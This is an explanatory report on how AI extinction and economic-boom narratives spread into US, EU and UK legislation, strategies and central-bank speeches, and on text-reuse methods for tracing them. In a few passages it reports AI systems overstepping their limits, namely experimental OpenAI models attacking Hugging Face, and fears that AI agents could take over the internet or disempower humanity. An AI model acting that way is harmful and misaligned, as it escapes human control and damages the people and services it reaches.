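| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | American Legislative Exchange Council | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In total, there were 25 matches among 1,804 bills, or about 1.4 percent. Copying from these three templates was rare, though drafters may have copied from other bills or from unpublished templates.

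Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, a summary of their work, that the Lawyers' Committee text explicitly served as the foundation for the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, so this match does not have to be inferred. The sentence-by-sentence comparison also shows that the sponsors left out the model text's entire title on data security.

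Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee model bill, although the committee didn't release it until December of that year. The committee may have circulated drafts before then, or it may have borrowed from the bills. The study analyzed only the latest version of each bill, so some sponsors may have added the language after 2023.

The Record's earlier investigation, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, describes a confidential Workday draft whose language closely matched central parts of bills in six states. One shared clause limited the rules to software that an employer uses as the "controlling factor" in a decision. Critics argued that almost any employer could escape the rules, because no company would admit to relying on software that heavily. Workday replied that the law should distinguish such software from tools that merely inform a human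 decision.

James Maroney, the state senator behind the Connecticut bill, confirmed that Workday executives had sent him their model and that he had considered its ideas. This is the clearest documented link in the case, but the bill fell below Pham and colleagues' similarity threshold. Maroney was still revising the bill when The Record spoke to him, so the matching text may have disappeared later. Workday also told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois, where the bills did match. If that is true, the wording probably reached those states through other legislators. Maroney ran a working group of lawmakers from many states, and a Workday executive had presented to it.

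Pham and colleagues found matches in six states. CWA (2026), a union that campaigns against these bills, counts them in at least 11, including those six and Connecticut. The union may have counted bills that adopt the approach in different words, or bills introduced after the study ended.

None of these systems would have caught von der Leyen's quotation with its usual settings. Data Science for Social Good found that scores over 100 gave decent results, but 22 matching words score only 44. Wilkerson and colleagues' cutoff requires more than 500 matching characters, and the quoted statement has about 140. Pham and colleagues required ten matching sentences. To trace a slogan, researchers need to search for short pieces of it and read every match.

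### Following a number

Researchers can also trace a forecast, because two authors are unlikely to arrive independently at the same unusual figure. In 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could raise global output by up to $15.7 trillion in 2030. Anyone who finds "$15.7 trillion" in an official report can be fairly sure where it came from, even without a footnote. PwC also expressed the estimate as 14 percent of global GDP, so a search for the dollar amount alone misses some copies. Writers who repeat the figure can easily drop "up to", which makes an upper limit look like a prediction.

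Tracing a figure takes more context than tracing a phrase. A researcher should record what the figure measures (yearly growth or the total size of the economy), its target year, any conditions attached, whether it is the bottom, middle or top of a range, and whom the document cites. Without these details, forecasts that share an origin can look like independent support. India's 2018 national AI strategy cites an estimate that AI will add 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth by 2035. A 2017 review for the British government reported that AI could lift British growth from 2.5 to 3.9 percent by 2035, a gain of 1.4 points. Both estimates come from the consultancy Accenture, which compared a baseline with a scenario in which economies had fully absorbed AI.

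Caveats can disappear within a single document, as when the Dallas Fed's chart showed only the bottom of the Goldman Sachs range. Several retellings of that chart make the same error in its modest growth figure. A shared error is better evidence of copying than a shared correct number, because two writers can both read the original accurately but are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

### Ideas in new words

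All of these methods can miss text that a writer has reworded. Data Science for Social Good acknowledges that its tool treats synonyms as mismatches. To catch paraphrases, researchers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes letting a language model search a collection of bills by meaning and then run similarity measures on the bills it finds.

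Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, used embeddings to link lobby groups with members of the European Parliament between 2014 and 2019, comparing 48,970 position papers from 2,558 groups with members' speeches. Because texts that disagree can have similar embeddings, they also tested for entailment, meaning whether one text follows logically from another.

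No list of true links exists, so Suresh and colleagues checked their results against retweets between members and lobby groups, and against meetings that members had disclosed. Their best method scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the method finds shared views. But a retweet shows agreement, and a politician may have agreed with a lobby group for years before the group wrote anything. The researchers explicitly don't claim that a link means influence.

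Other measures ask whether a text changed the conversation. In 2018 Barron, Huang, Spang and DeDeo studied speeches from the first parliament of the French Revolution in this way. A simplified version has three parts:

novelty = average distance from the texts just before

transience = average distance from the texts just after

resonance = novelty − transience

Suppose distances run from 0 to 1, and a minister's speech on extinction by AI is 0.8 from the ministry's previous 20 speeches and 0.5 from the next 20. Its resonance is the difference, 0.3, because later speeches moved toward it. An equally unusual speech that nobody followed would be 0.8 from both sets, so its resonance would be 0.

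Resonance doesn't depend on shared wording, which makes it useful for studying narratives. But a positive score doesn't show that the minister influenced later speakers, since an outside event could have influenced them all.

### When a match misleads

Some writers quote a sentence in order to reject it. A minister might write, "We do not accept that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." That line contains seven of the eight five-word sequences, so its containment is 0.88, higher than the 0.63 scored by the invented minister who agreed with the statement. Because containment measures shared wording and not agreement, someone has to read each match and record the writer's stance.

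A small edit can also alter a rule's legal effect while barely affecting its alignment score. Replacing "shall" with "should" turns a legal requirement into a recommendation, but in a 50-word clause it lowers the score by only three points out of 100.

Two documents may match because both copied a third. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers official advice on AI in schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming's guidance uses a template from TeachAI, an education initiative, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template. A researcher who didn't have the template could see the matching wording and wrongly conclude that the earliest of these states had influenced the others.

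Memon and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing every state directly with the template. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases, though overlap inflates this total, since one copied passage of 1,000 words contains 991 such phrases. The documents cite 328 different sources, and on average two states share about one in eight of the sources that either cites (a Jaccard similarity of 0.13). Neighboring states were no more alike than distant ones. States cited each other 61 times, but a state said it had taken something specific from the other in only 8 of those cases. Much of what these documents share comes from federal law and a few national non-profits.

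A document can also pick up an idea without any of its original wording. A committee paper from the California State Assembly describes the risks of the most advanced AI models as speculative and remote for now, but with consequences that "may be catastrophic or even existential". This is close to the extinction narrative, yet the passage shares no five-word sequence with the 2023 statement. Its drafters may have known the statement well, or they may have taken the idea from one of many other sources.

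Officials sometimes say where an idea came from. Senator Wiener's office has written that New York's RAISE Act on AI safety "built on SB 53", the California law that Wiener sponsored. A sponsor has an interest in claiming credit, so the claim is worth checking with the New York drafters. Asking them would also reveal borrowed ideas that comparing texts could not.

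## How far has the extinction narrative entered legislatures?

Members of the US Congress have discussed human extinction by AI since at least 2023, and in September 2026 two of them included a version of this narrative in a bill. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law based on it. A single member can make a statement or introduce a bill, but a law needs majorities in both chambers and normally the signature of the president, Donald Trump, who calls the fear of extinction a hoax. The evidence for Europe and Britain is thinner and concerns governments more than parliaments.

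### Forums and hearings, 2023 to April 2026

In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators invited experts to a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction six months earlier.

The title doesn't show what the participants believed. One skeptic was Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* set out three ways in which advanced AI might destroy humanity. A system with the wrong aims could launch weapons, terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, or AI could locate a rival's nuclear forces so well that deterrence fails. She compared these fears with the worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy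 the Earth.

Omaar did not completely dismiss the fears. Because policymakers can't tell which experts are right, she proposed an institute to watch for AI that could equal human reasoning (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), much as astronomers listen for alien signals.

The four senators published recommendations in 2024, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their passage on AGI. They noted that people disagree about what AGI is and asked Senate committees to establish how likely it is and how large its risks would be before designing a policy. The passage does not use the word "doomsday" or specify the risks. Four offices had to agree on the text, which may explain the caution.

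House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force, which ended 2024 with a 253-page report and 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, has argued that Congress can't ignore the end of humanity while people like the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton worry about it, even if the chance is one in a thousand. A codebook that classifies speakers by whether they assert, report or reject the extinction narrative fits his argument poorly, because he takes no position on whether extinction is likely but still wants Congress to act on the possibility.

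Members were more explicit in June 2025, when the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told them that the United States was in one race against China for commercial dominance and another, toward superintelligence, that was "humanity against time and our own creation".

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects committee members' reactions. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country that lost control of its systems could give rise to an independent superintelligent actor. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi,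 said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

The hearing was mainly about beating China, but Tokuda's question connected that competition to extinction: the danger to humanity could come from Beijing or Moscow losing control of a machine. A program that gave the whole hearing a single label would probably label it "race" and miss the talk of extinction.

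The starkest warning at the hearing came from outside the AI industry. Jack Clark of Anthropic also testified, and *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, criticizes him for repeatedly retreating to lesser concerns. That same week, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate later rejected overwhelmingly. Alarm at one hearing is therefore weak evidence of what the rest of Congress is ready to do.

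Much of the alarm about AI in Congress concerns harms other than extinction, such as job losses. In a Senate speech on 25 February, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, asked how people would feed their families if AI and robots eliminated millions of jobs (Congressional Record, 2026).

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a similar mixture at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared that AI's effects could lead to "a revolution on our hands". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire" because Congress had failed to set rules. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, came closest to the extinction narrative when he asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, told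 the lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund research on AI safety.

Min and Frost were not talking about human extinction, and Crane asked a question without making a claim.

### September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. In July, OpenAI's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store AI code.

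On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this above 10 percent within the next decade, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

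Within three days, coverage had begun to merge the forecasts. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, summarizes the warnings as extinction "in the next decade". The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) attributes a ten-year deadline to Coxon, misspells his name and wrongly calls his former colleagues executives. Anyone tracing the claim into later speeches could use such errors to identify which version a speaker had read.

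Coxon's sentence is also a claim about what AI developers believe. A legislator can repeat it accurately without thinking extinction is likely, which probably made it easier to pass on.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week. Solender reports that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up". His fellow Arizona senator, Ruben Gallego, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said lawmakers were drafting a bill on catastrophic risks. The Korea Daily names Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as his partners on the bill.

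Some of these proposals were older than the warnings. Sanders had announced his ban five days before Coxon's post. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting an existing bill that would require AI developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. His Republican partner on that bill, Nathaniel Moran, responded to the warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for careful policymaking. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported two days after Coxon's post that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill the following week, so Cruz's group had probably also started before the post. The warnings clearly produced a burst of statements, but a count of the proposals members mentioned that week would overstate how many the warnings prompted.

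The leaders of Congress did much less. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centers. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority. One senior committee Democrat, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. This member still supported a select committee because it would spare other committees' staff from having to learn about AI, which shows that support for a response to the extinction narrative can come from someone who rejects it.

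The executive branch rejected the narrative. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the warnings to a fear of data centers and of change. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

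Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six social media posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that in one he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". He compared the fear with warnings about climate change and with the investigation into his links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He also claimed that there is a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and that only China is happy about it.

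President Trump repeats the extinction story in order to deny it, so a count that ignored stance would show him joining the discussion in the same week as people who believe the story.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (15 September 2026) described agreement in Congress as elusive. A week later at the United Nations, Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead of China.

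### What reached a bill, and what became law

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills before Congress in mid-September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Only a few respond to the danger of losing control of AI. The most radical of these is a ban on superintelligence, which Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three later proposals that they consider serious.

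| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provision | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi (D) | AGI must be aligned with human values and obey laws that apply to people | Announced June 2025 |
| Kill-switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must let a person shut an AI system down | Introduced before the September warnings |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, new federal department | Unveiled September 2026 |
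| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | New regulator tests advanced AI and can block dangerous models | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | The same, and developers need approval before release | Introduced by December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | The same structure with the least detailed rules | Revised by December 2026 |

The sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill shows how a narrative can become a legal definition. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

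The first definition matches the main idea of the singularity narrative, that machines overtake people, and the second matches the part of the extinction narrative in which humanity loses control. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the summary, so a search for the usual terms would miss the bill that takes the narrative most seriously. News reports did mention the destruction of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the second definition as "destruction or disempowerment", and Roll Call describes AI "capable of destroying humanity".

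The first definition is also so broad that a court could read it to cover some systems now on sale, since current AI models already match people on many tasks. Sanders and Casar's bill would cover less extreme systems separately, and lists "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The bill's penalties reach 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders publicly gave several other reasons for the bill, including the risk of a Chernobyl-scale accident and threats to democracy and the financial system. The extinction narrative is therefore one of several motives for the bill, but the only one that fits a permanent ban on a single kind of AI.

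Employees of AI companies supported the bill in writing. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Other AI safety advocates were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

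The three proposals Hashim and colleagues discuss are milder and may have better prospects, since one has a Republican sponsor. They would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, also describes Democrats turning to the most serious dangers.

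A ban on superintelligence is hard to justify without some version of the extinction narrative, but a senator could support a testing regime out of concern about cyberattacks, biological weapons or ordinary product safety. Passing a milder bill of this kind would therefore be weak evidence that Congress had accepted the narrative.

The Trump administration has likewise adopted controls that people who believe AI could cause extinction also want, even though the president calls extinction a hoax. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval process would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The White House's "SI Force", a task force on superintelligence, has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

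The AI laws Congress has passed address more immediate harms than extinction. The most prominent, the Take It Down Act, passed the House 409 to 2 and bans publishing intimate images of others without their consent, including images made with AI. States have gone further on safety. California and New York have laws on the most advanced models, and in September 2026 California added rules for independent auditors of AI products. Most state AI bills would regulate AI in some way, but usually for reasons unrelated to extinction.

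### Two measurements of Congress

Two attempts to measure what all of Congress thinks about AI reached apparently opposite results in 2026. The first found no clear party split, and the second found a strong one.

The first exercise appeared on the online forum LessWrong on 16 January and is narrated on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026). Its author used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score the statements on three scales: how seriously the member takes AGI, how much they worry about a danger to humanity, and how far they think in terms of competition with China. The author then plotted the scores against a measure of each member's political ideology.

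The models found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members took AGI seriously. The list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders.

NOTUS published the second measurement around June. Anusha Mathur, an editor there, read members' statements and bills and classified 256 members as "critical", "positive" or "mixed". (The party figures, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and 3 independents, add up to 255.) Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive toward AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party took the other party's usual position.

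The two results are compatible because the first project measured whether a member expects very powerful AI, while the second measured whether the member wants to promote or restrain AI. The table shows how each project would classify four hypothetical members.

| Member's public position | January exercise: takes AGI seriously? | NOTUS: attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is close, and the United States must build it first | Yes | Positive |
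| AGI is close, and it could kill everyone | Yes | Critical |
| AI threatens privacy | No | Critical |
| AI needs more power plants | No | Positive |

If Republicans mostly hold the first and fourth positions and Democrats the second and third, NOTUS will find a wide gap between the parties and the January exercise will show none. The actual examples from NOTUS, neither of which concerns extinction, fit this pattern. NOTUS counted a remark on privacy by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, as evidence of a critical view, and an article on building permits by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as evidence of a positive one.

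In the January list, the parties differed more on AI's danger than on its power. The author labeled nine of the ten Democrats and Sanders as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, one of them a "maybe". The other Republicans worried mainly about losing a race to China. Most scores on the scale for danger to humanity looked like noise, but Democrats had most of the highest ones.

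Other differences between the two projects could have affected the results. They were almost half a year apart, and members' positions may have hardened in that time. One project left out 151 members and the other about 280, and silent members may differ from those who spoke.

Neither project checked its labels against those of independent coders. The January author checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. Tokuda's place on the list is based on very few statements, and the author's quotation from her is a question from the June 2025 hearing. Crane isn't on the list, although he raised the destruction of humanity himself three months later.

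Unusually, NOTUS asked the members themselves. Mathur emailed all of them, interviewed ten and received statements from 38 more. About a dozen Democrats then moved out of the "critical" group, which cut the share of Democrats in it from roughly 68 percent to just under 60. Min was one of them. He had been classed as critical because he warned of "a revolution" at the April roundtable, but his office then sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation".

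The check may have made the labels more accurate, but the labels may also reflect how members want to be seen. Staff from many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical", while only one Republican office asked for a change, to "very positive". Mathur concluded that some Democrats are uncomfortable with seeming fully opposed to AI.

The January exercise comes closer to measuring the extinction narrative because it had a scale for danger to humanity, but that scale gave its least clear result. Both projects relied on public statements of every kind, including interviews and articles, so they describe legislators rather than legislative documents.

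### The missing counts

No one appears to have counted terms such as "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "AGI" over time in the Congressional Record or in Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, although this would be the obvious way to measure the extinction narrative there. Published counts use broader terms. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), for example, researchers searched the Congressional Record back to 1995 for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but not for the abbreviations, so they would have missed a speech that warned of extinction but referred only to "AI".

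Counts of narrower terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" would be easy to misread. In Congress, "AGI" usually means adjusted gross income, so a debate on tax credits could be miscounted as one about AI. "Superintelligence" was a fairly safe term until September 2026, when Trump said he would use it for AI in general because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". If the word became more common after that, the rise might reflect loyalty to the president's vocabulary and his framing of AI as a race, rather than concern about extinction.

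The Congressional Record also covers only what happens on the floor of the House and Senate. The 2023 forum, the 2025 hearing and the 2026 roundtable all took place elsewhere, and many members responded to Coxon on X. A search of the Record alone would find Sanders's speech on jobs and miss most of the talk about extinction.

Lists of bills don't fill the gap. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) groups active bills by what they would regulate, such as consumer protection or the duties of developers. That helps a company's lawyers, but two bills in the same group may rest on different narratives. A useful count would need to combine floor speeches, hearings and bill texts, and people would have to read each match for its meaning and stance. There were so few relevant passages in any year before 2026 that a small team could probably do this by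 hand.

### The European Union and Britain

The closest published study of EU texts looks at risk more generally. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) studied EU policy-related documents and media articles using language-processing software and close reading by people. They organized the study around two events, the spread of general-purpose AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the introduction of the EU's AI Act.

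The study found that the texts' main themes were cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power across regions, education in how AI works, and the consequences of large-scale risks. Extinction isn't among them, although large-scale risks could include it. Von der Leyen's 2023 quotation of the extinction statement therefore seems less typical of EU discussion than its fame suggests. The study does not rule out a small but growing extinction narrative, because a list of main themes, like a topic model, can miss rare ones.

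The narrative seems to have had more effect in Britain, at least on ministers. In March 2023 the government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. By the end of the year it had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) studies this change using methods of policy analysis that stress the role of ideas. She concludes that the release of new AI models caused widespread fear of "existential threats", and that the UK changed its approach to AI because policymakers perceived a crisis and a threat to humanity. She argues that setting the agenda in this way is becoming a distinct form of power.

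The sequence of events fits her account, but it doesn't separate the frame's effect from the technology's. ChatGPT impressed ministers as well as the people who warned them, and might have led to a testing institute even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Personal connections make the frame's influence more plausible. The investor Ian Hogarth wrote the 2023 essay on "God-like AI" that Omaar criticized at the Senate forum. Two months after the essay appeared, the government chose him to lead the task force that became the institute.

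Another British proposal shows how hard it is to identify an idea's source. Omaar recounts that in October 2023 two technologists, Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, called for an international panel on AI safety modeled on the UN's climate panel. A few weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a plan for one. But von der Leyen had suggested a similar panel in September, so the idea may not have passed directly from tech discourse to policy. All four may have picked up an idea that was already circulating.

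Britain's shift produced a summit and a public body but no law on extinction risk. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) argues that regulators should not neglect more mundane harms, such as AI's effects on journalism, film and public debate, while extinction makes the headlines.

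## How far has the boom narrative entered national strategies and central banks?

Many European governments published AI strategies between 2017 and 2020, several years before central bankers began to argue about AI and economic growth. Most of the promises researchers quote from these strategies are about better services and national standing, which is only a weak form of the boom narrative. Central bankers had to be more exact, because faster productivity growth could change the right level of interest rates. Kevin Warsh, who had argued that AI would help the US Federal Reserve cut rates, became its chair in May 2026. After its latest meeting, in October, the Fed's rate was a quarter of a percentage point higher than when he arrived.

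### Hope and fear in national strategies

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, read 22 national AI strategies from 21 European countries (1,068 pages). They marked passages that seemed to appeal to readers' emotions, grouped them into six themes and combined the themes into three narratives. Over six months, one of the researchers also sat on three committees that were drafting strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts.

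Bucher and colleagues use "narrative" to mean a recurring way of persuading people, even if it doesn't link a cause to a consequence. One narrative attaches values to AI by describing good AI as fair, transparent and helpful to workers, and bad AI as displacing workers or invading their privacy. Another ties AI to national identity and daily life. Germany's strategy is subtitled "AI made in Germany", and Finland's mentions that readers already ask Siri for advice. Czech drafters credited the word "robot" to the Czech writer Karel Čapek, although the robots in his play kill almost everyone and he said his brother Josef had thought of the word.

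Documents that use the last narrative contrast fear with hope to create urgency, then assign tasks to businesses, teachers and officials. Belgian drafters wrote that AI "can set us free" but that their country was "at risk of falling behind".

The hopes in these examples are modest. Belgians would have more time for family and creativity, Danes would get more individual medical treatment, and Germans would find parking spaces faster. The fears are of unemployment, biased recruitment software and losing a race to other countries. Bucher and colleagues note that policy documents also invoke superintelligence and the singularity, but neither is among the recurring narratives they found. Official texts of the period also include growth forecasts. India's strategy and the British review, for example, both took figures from the consultancy Accenture. A study of emotional language would probably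 miss these forecasts because they are not emotional appeals.

To check their reading, the researchers ran VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of sentences by adding up values for individual words. Most sentences scored as neutral or positive. The Austrian and Icelandic strategies had more negative sentences than most. Iceland's came early, Belgium's recurred throughout, and Germany's strategy grew more emotional toward the end.

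VADER is a poor judge of this particular subject. Its developers built it for social media posts, and its word list gives "intelligence" a positive value of 2.1. The program converts a sentence's total x into a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

The word "intelligence" counts as positive, so a sentence with no other emotional word, such as "The ministry will publish a report on artificial intelligence", scores about 0.48. The usual cutoff for a positive sentence is 0.05. Unless the researchers removed the word first, much of the measured optimism could come from the name of the technology. This affects the comparison between countries less, because all the strategies are about AI.

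The interviews are better evidence that drafters deliberately chose their tone. One adviser wanted the strategy to create "something like a political mandate for action" and complained of media "hysteria" about AI. Another described a country whose president had imposed the rhetoric. Three interviews are too few to show that this was typical, and Bucher and colleagues don't claim to know what readers felt. All 22 strategies predate ChatGPT by more than two years, so they can't show how governments reacted to it.

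The strategies might resemble one another because a narrative passed from government to government, but a common deadline explains at least their timing. In 2018 the European Commission asked every member state to have a strategy by the middle of 2019. Mettler and Gündüz, who also study these texts, suggest that governments use similar wording because a government that tells the same story as everyone else is harder to blame if the story turns out wrong.

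### Promises that help to make a future

Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. As Bucher and colleagues summarize it, the four governments present AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, and appeal to a "grand legacy" and to international competition.

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that a national strategy is partly a policy and partly a promise, and that the promise can help to make itself come true. A government that announces AI will transform its economy has a reason to fund AI research. The funding attracts researchers and companies, and officials can then point to the new companies as proof that the forecast was right. Shiller's self-fulfilling fear of unemployment works the same way, except that here a government starts the process deliberately and spends money on it.

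This is plausible but hard to test, since AI might have grown just as fast without the strategies. A researcher would need to compare countries with similar economies, only some of which made the promise and funded it. A ministry that writes that AI will transform the economy may be trying to attract investment, so a coder shouldn't assume that officials privately expect it to.

### Races and journeys

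Daniel Stone (2024) compared how different groups speak about AI in *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk at the University of Cambridge. His sample contains 300,000 words from political leaders, legislators, civil servants, company representatives, academics, advocates and members of the public commenting on social media in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of the material comes from committee meetings, where several of these groups discuss the same question.

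Stone sorted metaphors into 22 types with 48 subtypes. Race, journey, war and building metaphors dominate the sample. Industry speakers kept to race metaphors and civil servants to journey metaphors, in which a country makes progress and gets past obstacles. Political leaders used building, journey and war metaphors. Advocates and academics mixed many metaphors, which Stone considers a serious mistake because it leaves listeners without a single picture of who should do what.

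Stone argues that the race and journey metaphors sound much the same to a legislator, so a committee that hears a ministry describe AI as a journey and then a company describe it as a race may think the two agree. But only a race has a finish line and a prize. The prize matters for the boom narrative because the race metaphor assumes that winning is worthwhile, so a speaker can use it to imply that AI will make a country rich without giving a growth rate or explaining how.

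For the same reason, a count of race metaphors doesn't measure the boom narrative. In one of Stone's own examples, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the metaphor to ask senators for regulation. He told them that companies "race to be the first" and asked for testing at "regular checkpoints".

Stone takes the consistent language of industry and civil servants as a sign of deliberate choice, but it may only reflect habit, since people in one profession tend to write alike. Stone's talk is also openly meant to help advocates of safer and fairer AI win arguments, so its advice needs more evidence than its description of who says what. To show that metaphors matter, Stone cites an experiment in which 500 people read descriptions of crime as either a beast or a virus and then favored different remedies. This is some evidence about newspaper readers, but legislators may respond differently because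 they hear many metaphors in a week and have advisers and voters to consider.

### From a tool to a force in the economy

When central bankers mentioned AI in 2019, they mostly meant software that banks used and had to manage. By 2026 they also discussed AI as something that moves prices, jobs and interest rates. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) covers both in one speech. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, told economists in New York on 17 February that the Fed uses AI to translate old computer code. In a project to update hundreds of databases, the tools halved the time needed and found 30 percent more problems in testing than earlier migrations had. The rest of the speech describes three possible paths for the economy.

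If businesses adopt AI gradually, productivity grows as strongly as in the late 1990s or faster, and most displaced workers find new jobs. If AI's abilities grow exponentially and businesses adopt it very quickly, there is a "jobless boom", in which output soars and a large share of people become almost unemployable. If shortages of data, electricity or capital stall progress, the gains are small and investors may lose a lot of money. Barr considers the research so far most consistent with gradual adoption, though he doesn't rule out the other two scenarios.

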